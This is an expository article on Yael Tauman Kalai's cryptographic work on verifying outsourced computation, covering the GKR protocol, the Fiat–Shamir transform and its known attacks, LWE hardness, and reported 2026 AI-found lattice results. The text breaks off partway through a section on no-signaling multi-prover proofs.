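# Yael Tauman Kalai's work on proving that outsourced computation was done correctly, and what it offers for checking AI

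## The delegation problem and the 2008 interactive proof

Yael Tauman Kalai is a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works mainly on the delegation of computation. This field studies how a weak computer can check the result of a long computation done by a powerful, untrusted one. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awarded her the 2022 Prize in Computing for "breakthroughs in verifiable delegation of computation" and for contributions to cryptography (ACM, 2023).

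The delegation problem came up in the early 2000s, when Kalai was finishing her doctorate at MIT under Shafi Goldwasser and people had just begun to talk about cloud computing. In Quanta Magazine's *The Cryptographer Who Ensures We Can Trust Our Computers*, Kalai gives two reasons for a customer to doubt a remote server's answer: the server's owner may skip work to save money, and machines make random errors. The customer could check the answer by redoing the computation, but then there would be no point in delegating it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) add the example of volunteer computing in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a paper they first presented in 2008. In the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, thousands of strangers test ranges of numbers for primes of a special form, and a volunteer could report to the central server that a range contains no such prime without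 having tested it.

Cruder remedies include sending the same job to several servers and comparing the answers, or insisting on tamper-resistant hardware. In *State of the Art Report*, a survey of the field from Aarhus University, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) point out that replication assumes unrelated failures, which does not hold in clouds where every machine runs the same hardware and software. A proof of correctness needs no such assumption. However, they also explain that it establishes only that the server ran the program it was given, not that the program was the right one to run.

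### Provers, verifiers and short certificates

The prover does the computation and tries to convince the verifier, who checks the claim. A proof system between them is defined by two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with very small probability, whatever the prover does. If this probability, called the soundness error, starts at one half, the parties can reduce it by repeating the protocol. The chance that a false claim passes 40 independent runs is below one in a trillion.

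For delegation, *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) also limits the time that checking and proving can take. If the computation takes T steps, checking must take far fewer than T steps, and proving must take at most a number of steps polynomial in T, since even a data centre cannot handle an exponential overhead.

Some claims meet these requirements with an ordinary written proof. To show that a road map has a round trip visiting every town once, the prover writes down the trip. Many other claims seem to have no such proof. Kalai's example, on the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023), is the claim that Black has a winning strategy from a given mid-game chess position. The only proof she can think of lists Black's next move, then Black's reply to each possible move by White, and so on, so it grows exponentially with the length of the game. Nobody has proved in general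 that no shorter proof exists, but it is widely believed. Complexity theorists likewise do not expect a typical long computation of T steps to have a written proof that anyone can check in much less than T steps.

Two changes to the notion of proof get around this. One is interaction, which Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. Kalai explained the idea to Quanta with a chess example. Someone who doubts that she can win from a given position can play against her, or send a grandmaster to do it. If she beats the grandmaster, that is good evidence that she was right, but it doesn't measure how much doubt remains. Interactive proofs replace the grandmaster's skill with random questions, which make that doubt measurable. The questions have to be random because a prover who could predict them all could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the result would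 be an ordinary written proof again.

The other change weakens soundness. In an interactive proof in the strict sense, soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. An argument is a proof system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power, usually under a cryptographic assumption. False claims may then have convincing "proofs", but anyone who found one could also, for instance, factor very large numbers. A succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, is an argument in which one short message certifies a long computation. Much of Kalai's later work concerns SNARGs. The 2008 protocol is an interactive proof in the strict sense, so its soundness doesn't depend on a cryptographic assumption.

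### The sum-check protocol

The core of the 2008 protocol is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It lets a verifier confirm the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of points while evaluating the polynomial at just one.

A small example shows the mechanism. The prover claims a value for the sum of g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y over all choices of x and y from {0, 1}. All arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that only the remainder after division by 97 is kept. The four values of g are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so an honest prover claims that the sum is 9.

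The prover first adds up over y only, leaving x as a variable X, and sends the resulting line, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 1. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9. Then the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and sends it. At 5 the line has the value 36, so the claim is now that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 16Y + 10. The verifier checks that this line's values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 26, add up to 36. The verifier then picks a second random number, say 7, and finds that the line's value there is 122, or 25 modulo 97. Finally, the verifier computes g(5, 7) directly, gets 105 + 10 + 7 = 122, which is also 25 modulo 97, and accepts.

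Suppose the prover claims 10 instead. It can't send the true line, 7X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 9 and the verifier would reject. It has to send a different line, such as 8X + 1, whose values 1 and 9 add up to 10. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at X = 0. Unless the verifier's random number is 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance, the prover is left with a new false claim. If the challenge is 5, the prover must now defend 41, when the true value is 36. It must send another wrong line, such as 21Y + 10, which passes only if the next challenge is the point where it meets the true line, 16Y + 10. If the challenge is 7, the wrong line gives 60, but the verifier computes 25 and rejects. Over both rounds, the prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/97.

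In general, suppose the polynomial has m variables, with degree at most d in each, over a field F (a finite number system with addition, multiplication and division). The error is then at most md/|F|, so a large enough field makes it as small as one likes. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms. The prover still has to add them, but the verifier avoids that work through a protocol of 30 rounds, each with one short polynomial and one random number.

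By 1992 Adi Shamir had used these ideas to prove that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, the theorem known as IP = PSPACE. His protocol was useless for delegation because the honest prover needed exponential time. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, shows that even for a computation that needs only logarithmic memory, the prover's time grows faster than any polynomial. Researchers of that period called the prover Merlin, after the wizard. The 2008 paper is subtitled "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after J. K. Rowling's word for people without magic, because its prover runs in polynomial time.

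### The GKR protocol, layer by layer

Cryptographers call the protocol GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It treats the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates are arranged in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input in layer D, and each gate takes its two numbers from the next layer toward the input. The circuit's depth is D, and its size, S, is the number of gates.

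Kalai (2024), in *The GKR Protocol*, her lecture notes for an MIT course, starts from a simpler idea. If the claimed output is false and the prover gives values consistent with it for the two gates feeding it, at least one of those values must also be false. The verifier could pick one of the two at random, ask about the gates that feed it, and continue down to the input, which the verifier knows. But the verifier is sure of catching the lie only if it picks a false value at every layer. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), a later version of the notes, puts the chance of that at 2^−D for a circuit of depth D, which is about one in a million at depth 20.

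GKR keeps the descent, but each claim now concerns a polynomial that encodes a whole layer, rather than the value of one gate. Each gate in layer i has a label of s bits. Exactly one polynomial in s variables, Vᵢ, has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals each gate's value at that gate's label. For a layer with two gates of values 4 and 9, labelled 0 and 1, it is V(z) = 4 + 5z. If the prover changes the 9 to a 10, the polynomial becomes 4 + 6z, which differs from the true one everywhere except at z = 0. One wrong gate value changes the polynomial at almost every point, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose it, even among millions of gates.

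What links one layer to the next is an equation. In Thaler's version, which is slightly simpler than the original, it reads:

Vᵢ(z) = Σ over all labels b, c of [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) · Vᵢ₊₁(c) ]

Here addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. On labels, addᵢ(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z is an addition gate fed by gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. multᵢ does the same for multiplication gates. Both extend to polynomials in the same way as the gate values. When z is a label, only one term of the sum can be nonzero, and the equation gives the gate's value as the sum or product of its two inputs. Since both sides have degree at most 1 in each variable of z and agree on all labels, they agree everywhere.

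The right-hand side is a sum of a low-degree polynomial over many points, which is what sum-check handles. The protocol therefore runs as follows.

1. The prover states the output. This gives a claim about V₀ at one point.
2. The parties run sum-check on the equation. The verifier ends up needing the summed polynomial at one random point (b\*, c\*). The wiring part the verifier can work out. The rest depends on Vᵢ₊₁(b\*) and Vᵢ₊₁(c\*), which would require evaluating the circuit, so the prover supplies both values.
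3. One claim has turned into two, and if that went on the number would double at every layer. To merge them, the parties draw the line through b\* and c\*. The prover sends the polynomial q that Vᵢ₊₁ traces out along that line. The verifier checks that q has the two stated values in the right places, picks a random point on the line, and keeps only the claim that Vᵢ₊₁ equals q there.
4. The parties repeat this for the next layer. After D layers the remaining claim concerns the polynomial that encodes the input, and the verifier evaluates it directly.

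A circuit with one gate, which multiplies the inputs 4 and 9, illustrates every step, again modulo 97. The prover claims that the output is 36. The wiring polynomial is (1 − b)·c, which among bit values is 1 only for b = 0 and c = 1, so the claim is that (1 − b)·c·V(b)·V(c) sums to 36 when b and c range over 0 and 1. Here V(z) = 4 + 5z, which gives the two inputs at z = 0 and z = 1. The prover sends the polynomial 9(1 − X)(4 + 5X), whose values at 0 and 1 are 36 and 0, which add up to the claimed 36. The verifier picks X = 3, where the polynomial equals 46. The prover then sends −38·Y·(4 + 5Y), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 46. The verifier picks Y = 2, where this polynomial equals 3. To check that value, the verifier needs V(3) and V(2), which the prover says are 19 and 14. The verifier confirms that (1 − 3)·2·19·14 is 3 modulo 97. To merge the two claims about V into one, they use the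 line 3 − t, which passes through 3 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1, and the prover sends q(t) = 19 − 5t as the values of V along it. The verifier picks t = 10, which leaves the claim that V equals 66 at the point 90. The verifier knows the inputs, so it computes V(90) = 4 + 5·90 = 454, which is 66 modulo 97, and accepts.

The verifier accepts a false output only if some random challenge is one of the few points where a wrong polynomial agrees with the right one. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the chance of this at 7mδ/|F| per layer, where m is the number of variables in a gate label, δ is the maximum degree of the wiring polynomials, and |F| is the size of the field. For a circuit with D layers, a field with at least 700·m·D·δ elements therefore keeps the total error to at most one percent.

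### What the theorem gives

For a circuit of size S and depth D on an input of length n, with a regular wiring pattern, the verifier runs in time about n + D up to logarithmic factors, and the prover runs in time polynomial in S. The original theorem gives the verifier's time as n multiplied by a polynomial in D and log S; Thaler's notes and later papers give the sum. The parties exchange about D numbers, also up to logarithmic factors. The protocol is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power and needs no cryptographic assumption. Such a protocol, with a polynomial-time honest prover and a nearly linear-time verifier, is called a doubly-efficient interactive proof.

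The gain is large for computations that parallelise well, because those have shallow circuits. Thaler counts at most 2·log S rounds of sum-check per layer, with three field elements in each round. For a circuit with about a million gates and depth 20, that makes 2,400 field elements, and the merging steps add about 400 more. If each element takes eight bytes, the prover sends a little over 20 kilobytes.

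Although the prover's running time is polynomial in S, a direct implementation takes time proportional to S³, which is far too slow for a circuit with a million gates. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced this to about S·log S in the first implementation, using the fact that the wiring polynomials are zero on almost all combinations of labels. The protocol works best on circuits with repeated structure, such as those for matrix multiplication, which later made it attractive for neural networks.

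The condition on wiring allows a verifier to check a circuit without having time to read it. The theorem requires the circuit to be log-space uniform, meaning that a small program with very little memory can generate it, and the verifier works from that program. For some circuits, the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials unaided. For the rest, Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover supply the values and prove them correct in a second run of the protocol, on a circuit simple enough for the verifier to handle alone. The theorem does not cover irregular circuits with no short description. For these, the verifier can read the whole circuit once before the input arrives, but it can use the data it prepares for only one proof, because reusing them destroys soundness.

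### Deep circuits and many rounds

Depth is the more serious restriction. If each step of a computation needs the result of the step before, the circuit is about as deep as the computation is long, and a verifier whose running time grows with D saves no time. It does still save memory, as the 2008 paper shows that logarithmic memory is enough to verify every polynomial-time computation. The number of rounds also grows with D, so both parties have to stay online for a long exchange. The exchange also convinces only the verifier who chose the challenges. Kalai compares it to a banknote whose owner can prove it genuine in conversation but cannot pass that proof on with the note. Because of this limitation, she and others later looked for ways to remove the interaction.

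*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) replaced the dependence on depth with a dependence on memory. Its protocol covers every polynomial-time computation whose memory is a small enough power of the input length n, however sequential the computation is. The prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier runs in almost linear time, and the number of rounds is constant. Kalai states the general trade-off for any fixed ε > 0. A computation with time T and memory M has an interactive proof in which the verifier's time is about M·T^ε and the prover's is polynomial in T.

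The idea is to cut a long computation into pieces. The prover sends k snapshots of the machine's memory, taken at regular intervals, and then proves k shorter statements, each of the form "the machine gets from this snapshot to the next in t steps". The method is efficient only if proving k such statements together takes little more work than proving one. The parties can then apply it repeatedly, with t growing by a factor of k each time.

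*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which Kalai co-wrote, reduced that overhead. An interactive proof is unambiguous if, at every point, only one answer leaves the prover a realistic chance of success. Both the 2016 and the 2025 protocols run the k proofs side by side with the same challenges, and the prover sends only a checksum of its k answers. The checksum consists of the values, at a few random points, of the polynomial that encodes those answers. If the prover departs from the unique correct answers in only a few of the k proofs, it gets caught because the checksum pins those few down, and if it departs in many, the verifier exposes it by picking a small random subset of the statements and continuing with those alone.

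The two protocols differ in how the verifier checks answers it has seen only as a checksum. In 2016 the prover opened selected positions in all k proofs, which takes at least k bits of communication. Berger and colleagues have the prover run GKR on the circuit that checks all k conversations at once. That circuit is very wide, but its depth grows only logarithmically with k, so running GKR on it takes little communication. If the single proof has ℓ rounds with a bits in each, the 2016 batch needed at least (poly(a)·k^ε + k)·ℓ^(1/ε) bits of communication. The new one needs about a·ℓ² bits plus a polynomial in ℓ, up to factors logarithmic in k. However, it increases the number of rounds by a factor polylogarithmic in k, while the 2016 batch kept the increase within a constant factor.

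Batches that take less computation can be repeated more times before the total becomes impractical. For computations with polynomial memory, the 2016 technique had reached running times of n^((log n)^δ) for a small constant δ, well below one half. The 2025 paper reaches n^O(√(log n / log log n)). Both exceed every polynomial but fall far short of the exponential times that polynomial memory permits. The improvement concerns very large n, since even for n = 2^64 the square root is only about 3.3. It therefore advances the theory of which computations have such proofs more than it changes anything a cloud customer would notice. The 2025 paper left open whether IP = PSPACE holds in full with an efficient prover, a question Kalai had singled out as fundamental in 2018. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) returns to that question.

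Even a complete answer would not cover every computation. Anyone with enough memory to trace every possible conversation with the verifier can work out whether the best prover would succeed, and so can check the claim without a prover. A computation that needs far more memory than that therefore cannot have an interactive proof that requires so little work from the verifier. Kalai concludes that computations whose memory use is close to their running time cannot be delegated with unconditional soundness, so the verifier has to rely on an argument instead.

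## Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash function, 2003 to 2026

In the 2008 protocol, the verifier sends only random numbers as its challenges and can leave all its checks until the conversation is over. The interaction would therefore be unnecessary if the prover could generate the random numbers itself without being able to steer them. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to do this in 1986, now called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover computes each challenge by applying a public hash function, a short program that scrambles a text of any length into a number of fixed length, to the conversation so far. It then publishes the whole conversation as one message, which anyone can check by recomputing the hashes and running the verifier's checks.

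In the sum-check example, the prover claims that g sums to 9 and sends the line 7X + 1. Under the transform, it computes the challenge itself instead of waiting for the verifier's, by hashing a text containing g, the number 9 and the line, and reducing the result modulo 97. If this gives 5, the protocol continues as before, with the claim that the remaining sum is 36. The text has to include g, because otherwise the prover could compute the challenge first and then choose a g to suit it.

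A hash function lets a cheating prover test lines in private. Suppose again that it claims 10. The lines whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10 have the form (10 − 2b)X + b, one for each b from 0 to 96, and all but one of them meet the true line at exactly one point. In a live conversation, the prover must choose a line before it sees the challenge, so it escapes detection with probability 1/97. With a hash function, it can try all 96 useful lines and look for one whose hash is the point where it meets the true line. If hash values behave like random numbers, it finds one with probability of about 63 percent, and the claim it has left to prove is then true.

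A larger field solves this problem. With about 2^128 elements, a prover that computes 2^60 hashes succeeds in this round with probability about 2^−68, less than one in 10^20. The error must be tiny in every round. Forty consecutive runs of a protocol with an error of one half are enough to stop a cheater facing a live verifier, but when a hash function supplies the challenges, the cheater can redo each run until it gets a challenge that suits it. That takes about two attempts per run, or 80 in total.

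These calculations treat the hash function as truly random, meaning each new input gets an independent random value that nobody can learn without querying the function. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway made this idealisation, the random oracle model, a standard tool in 1993. In the model, a cheater can only keep trying inputs in the hope that one works. But a real hash function is a short public program that a cheater can study and run inside other computations.

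### The 2003 counterexample

In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat–Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Goldwasser and Kalai did the same for the Fiat–Shamir transform, which was originally designed to turn identification schemes into digital signatures. In an identification scheme, people prove who they are by answering a random challenge. Goldwasser and Kalai found identification schemes that are secure when run live but give forgeable signatures whichever hash function replaces the challenge.

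Their construction adapts a technique of Boaz Barak's. It starts from a secure protocol and gives the prover a second way to succeed. The verifier also accepts if the prover committed to a program at the start and can show that this program, run on the prover's opening message, outputs the challenge. This doesn't help a cheater in a live run, because the verifier picks the challenge at random after the commitment, and a program chosen beforehand is unlikely to predict it. After the transform, the challenge is the hash of the opening message, so a cheater who commits to the code of the hash function always succeeds.

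This trick needs a commitment shorter than the program, because the protocol has to work against hash functions of any length. Many programs therefore share the same commitment. A prover with limited computing power cannot find two of them, but an unlimited prover could wait for the challenge and then find a program that fits both the challenge and the commitment. The protocol is therefore only an argument, meaning that it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. The result left open whether the transform is safe for interactive proofs that are sound against unlimited provers, such as sum-check and GKR. There was some reason to hope so, because in those protocols, for any false claim and given message, only a few challenges let a cheating prover succeed, however much it can compute.

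In 2013, Kalai and six co-authors, led by Nir Bitansky, showed that the usual kind of security proof, using only a falsifiable assumption, cannot establish that any hash function safely replaces the verifier's challenges in all interactive proofs. An assumption is falsifiable if a test could confirm that an attacker had broken it. Later work therefore either made stronger assumptions or covered fewer protocols.

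### Correlation intractability

These later hash functions need a property called correlation intractability, which Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi defined in 1998. The definition involves a family of hash functions, one for each key, and a rule that assigns each input a small set of bad outputs. The family is correlation intractable for that rule if any efficient algorithm, given a random key, has only a negligible chance of finding an input whose hash is in its bad set.

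In the sum-check example, the input is the line (10 − 2b)X + b and the bad output is the point where it meets 7X + 1:

Bad(b) = (1 − b) / (3 − 2b) modulo 97

For b = 1, the line is 8X + 1 and the bad challenge is 0, as before. A polynomial of degree d can have up to d bad challenges instead of one.

To see why this property is enough, suppose a cheater produces an accepted proof of a false claim. As in the live protocol, at least one challenge must be a point where the cheater's polynomial meets the correct one. That challenge is a hash of the preceding conversation, so the proof contains an input whose hash is bad. But no efficient algorithm can find such an input.

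### From obfuscation to learning with errors

Kalai, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum gave the first positive answer in *From Obfuscation to the Security of Fiat–Shamir for Proofs* (2017) by constructing a hash function that makes the transform secure for interactive proofs with a constant number of rounds. Their main assumption was that indistinguishability obfuscation exists and resists even sub-exponential attacks. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two identically behaving programs a scrambled version came from. They also assumed one-way functions of similar strength and an exponentially secure way to hide the input at which a program does something special. In 2017 nobody could build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, and Kalai and her coauthors described their hash function as far from practical.

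In *Fiat–Shamir: From Practice to Theory* (2019), Canetti and six co-authors replaced obfuscation with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. They obtained a non-interactive version of GKR that anyone can check, but had to assume that efficient attacks on the encryption do hardly better than guessing. The same year, Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian built hash functions using only the ordinary learning with errors (LWE) assumption, that noisy linear equations are hard to solve. These functions are correlation intractable for any rule with one bad output per input, provided that a program of a size fixed in advance can compute that output.

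In these constructions, the hash function's key contains an encrypted program. In normal use, this program does nothing of interest. In the security proof, it is replaced with the program that computes Bad. With the new key, the hash of an input never equals the bad output for that input, so a cheater cannot find an input where the two match. If a cheater succeeded with normal keys, that success could be used to tell which program the key contains. This would break the encryption, which the LWE assumption rules out.

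This doesn't immediately work for GKR. To compute the bad challenge, a program needs the correct polynomial for that round, and finding it can take about as long as the delegated computation. The hash function has to be at least as large as the hidden program, so a verifier recomputing the hashes would save nothing.

Ruta Jawale, Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang solved this problem in 2021. The correct polynomial in a given round depends on the earlier challenges but not on what the prover sent. Someone who knew those challenges in advance could write the polynomial into the hidden program, which would then only need to find where two short polynomials meet. The security proof relies on guessing the earlier challenges, and to make the guess feasible, the four designed a "lossy" hash function, whose key can be replaced undetectably with one that allows few possible challenges.

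The guess is still usually wrong, so the security proof requires LWE to be hard even for attackers with a lot of time. The sub-exponential LWE assumption states that, for some fixed δ > 0, no attack running in time 2^(n^δ) succeeds, where n is the number of unknowns. Under this assumption, every log-space uniform circuit of size S and depth D, on an input of length N, has a one-message proof. The message has length D·S^o(1), the verifier runs in time (D + N)·S^o(1), and the prover runs in time polynomial in S. The factor S^o(1) grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of S. Depth is still as much of a restriction as in the interactive protocol.

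Kalai, Alex Lombardi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan reached a similar result in 2023 without lattices. They assumed that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, an older problem related to discrete logarithms, is sub-exponentially hard. They had to redesign GKR so that its sum-check steps involve only cubic polynomials over special fields, because the hash functions available under this assumption can avoid bad challenges only if very shallow circuits can compute those challenges.

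### The 2025 attack

These special hash functions are slow, so engineers usually apply the transform with an ordinary, fast one and rely on the random oracle model. Until 2025, every protocol known to fail in this way had been designed to fail. Then *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, attacked a standard GKR-based argument that is used in practice.

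That argument handles claims with a witness, an extra input that the prover supplies, such as "I know a w for which this circuit outputs 1". In plain GKR, the verifier finishes by evaluating the polynomial that encodes the input. Here the verifier doesn't have w, which is part of the input, so the prover sends a short commitment to w at the start and later uses it to prove the value that the verifier needs. As in the 2003 counterexample, a short commitment binds only provers with limited computing power, so the protocol is an argument.

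For every hash function, the three constructed a circuit and a proof of a false statement about that circuit, which the verifier accepts. They then extended the attack to ordinary programs. Given any circuit C and any desired output y, they can build a circuit that computes the same function as C and produce an accepted proof that it outputs y, whether or not it does. The attack works because the program being proved can itself compute the hash function, and therefore the challenges meant to test the program. The random oracle model does not account for this, because it treats the hash function as truly random, and a circuit cannot compute a truly random function. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, used the paper in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) to argue that idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

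In these attacks, the cheater chooses the circuit to suit the hash function. The paper also has versions in which the circuit doesn't depend on the cryptographic components, but they need either very deep circuits or further assumptions. Nobody has shown how to attack a program that an honest developer wrote without regard to the hash function. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called these situations "still highly contrived" and expected no practical attacks to follow. His view is reasonable when the verifier wrote the program or can inspect it, but less reassuring when a stranger supplies the program, because testing how a circuit behaves cannot show whether it is one of the dangerous versions.

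The attack doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, which covers GKR without a witness. There the verifier knows the whole input, so every layer has one correct polynomial, which the prover cannot influence. The theorem also requires the circuit to be fixed before anyone draws the hash function's key. A better hash function would not make the argument with a witness secure, because the attack works for any hash function.

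One defence is to accept only circuits below a certain size or depth and to choose a hash function too complex for any of them to compute. This conflicts with recursion, a common technique in which one proof certifies that another is valid. The circuit then has to compute the hash function itself, so engineers prefer hash functions that are easy for circuits to compute. Another defence is to fix the program before choosing the hash function and to let only trusted people write it. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat–Shamir Transformation* (2025), by Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev, proposes a modified transform designed to resist attacks of this kind. None of these measures yields a proof, from an assumption like LWE, that the argument with a witness is secure.

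### How far LWE can be trusted

The LWE problem is to find a secret list of numbers from many linear equations about it, each slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is (10, 20), modulo 97. Ordinary elimination recovers it from the exact equations 3a + 5b = 33 and 7a + 2b = 13. If small errors change the right-hand sides to 34 and 12, elimination returns (80, 17) instead, because it multiplies and combines equations, which makes the errors grow with every step. With two unknowns, an attacker given enough equations could test all 9,409 possible secrets, but with several hundred unknowns there are far too many to test. According to *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of data for training AI models to attack LWE, no known classical or quantum algorithm solves suitable versions of the problem in polynomial time.

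Much of the confidence in LWE comes from a theorem in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors*, which Oded Regev first published in 2005 and posted again in 2024. The theorem relates LWE to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the distance from a grid point to its nearest neighbour. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating such distances in every lattice, including the hardest ones. Random LWE instances are therefore hard to solve as long as no efficient quantum algorithm can do this.

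The theorem doesn't show that the lattice problems themselves are hard. The evidence for their hardness is that many people have tried to solve them and failed. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024), Yilei Chen, who had co-written the 2019 paper with Canetti, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. Other researchers found an error within about a week, and Chen withdrew the claim.

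### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, with results found by an internal version of its model Claude. According to the Chinese analysis *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026), the papers total 541 pages and contain 132 main theorems with machine-checked proofs. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices.

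In plain LWE, all the coefficients in the equations are random. To save space, practical systems use structured versions called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which one row of n random coefficients determines a block of n equations. Each further row is a shifted copy of the one before, with a sign change. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks on these structured lattices had ignored the structure. The new algorithm exploits it. In May 2025, *Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Boudgoust, 2025) still listed the lack of a significant quantum speed-up against lattices as one of their advantages, which is no longer true of structured lattices.

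For blocks of size n and a fixed number of blocks, the algorithm takes about n^O(log n) steps on a quantum computer. This is far less than exponential time, but the hidden constants are enormous. The US standards for encryption and signatures based on Module-LWE use n = 256, for which n^(log n) without constants would be only 2^64. The attack would actually take more than 2^1000 quantum operations even on the smallest versions, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, includes several cryptographers who had received the results two weeks before publication. It expects the attack to improve and recommends standardising other kinds of cryptosystem.

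The findings on unstructured lattices matter most for Kalai's results, because the 2019 and 2021 theorems assume plain LWE. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured systems and no better classical attack on structured or unstructured ones. CIRG adds that some of the other findings strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices, and counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) likewise concludes that the research does not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. She has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption that usually relies on lattices. Her assessment and CIRG's both depend partly on one company's failure to find better attacks, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

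The results limit how these theorems could become practical. The obvious way to make an LWE-based hash function faster is to use structured lattices. An attack that takes n^O(log n) steps refutes sub-exponential hardness against quantum computers for the lattices it covers, and the 2021 proof needs sub-exponential hardness. Such an attack is still slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't strictly refute the ordinary hardness assumption. In *Now It Can Be Told*, written hours before the papers appeared, Aaronson (2026) expected the field to fall back on generic LWE despite its larger keys.

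Another attack from the same month is less of a threat to the 2021 proof, although it needs no quantum computer. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logical puzzles. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, obtains running times of roughly 2^(n/√log n) in favourable cases. This is below 2^n but above 2^(n^δ) for every δ less than 1, so the attack does not refute sub-exponential hardness in the sense of the 2021 theorem.

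The 2023 result avoids lattices, but a large quantum computer could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem it relies on, using an algorithm known since the 1990s. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), Eli Ben-Sasson recommends hash-based cryptography as an additional option, including STARKs, a family of proof systems that he helped invent and that his company StarkWare sells. STARKs avoid lattices and have no known weakness against quantum computers. However, their non-interactive form uses an ordinary hash function to apply the Fiat–Shamir transform to an argument with short commitments, so their security proof relies on the random oracle model.

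## Short proofs for every polynomial-time computation, 2013 to 2025

The protocols described so far save the verifier little work on a computation that is both highly sequential and heavy on memory. Kalai and her co-authors removed both restrictions by starting from a different kind of proof, in which the verifier questions several provers that cannot communicate with one another. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced these multi-prover proofs in 1988. The provers find it hard to lie consistently, so the verifier can catch them by comparing their answers. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund soon proved that two provers are enough for any computation. For a computation of T steps, the verifier asks each prover one question, and the questions and answers have length polynomial in log T.

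A customer could hire two servers for this, but would have to be sure that they never communicate. Kalai considers that assumption unrealistic for cryptocurrencies and at best expensive for cloud computing. In 1999 Ingrid Biehl, Bernd Meyer and Susanne Wetzel proposed using encryption instead. In a modern version of their method, the verifier encrypts each question under a separate key and sends them all to a single prover. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the prover answer each question without decrypting it. The verifier then decrypts the answers and checks them. Since the prover cannot read the questions, it seems unable to let its answer to one depend on another.

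### Why encryption does not isolate the provers

Encryption gives a weaker guarantee than isolation. It ensures that the answers to any group of questions reveal nothing about the other questions, because otherwise an attacker could use the prover to break the encryption. Physicists call joint answers with this property a no-signaling strategy. Isolated provers always produce such answers, but they cannot carry out every no-signaling strategy.

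A game for two players shows the difference. A referee sends a random bit x to one player and a random bit y to the other. The players reply with bits a and b, and win if a XOR b = x AND y, which means their answers must differ if both received 1 and match otherwise.

Suppose the players agree on a plan and then go to separate rooms. The first answers a₀ or a₁ depending on x, and the second answers b₀ or b₁ depending on y. To win every time, they need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The first three conditions make all four bits equal, which contradicts the last. Every plan therefore fails for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of questions, so the players win at most 75 percent of the time.

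Let a be the result of a fair coin toss, and let b = a XOR (x AND y). These answers always win. Each answer on its own is a fair coin toss whatever the questions are, so neither reveals anything about the other player's question. The strategy is therefore no-signaling, but choosing b requires knowing both x and y, and isolated players don't know both.

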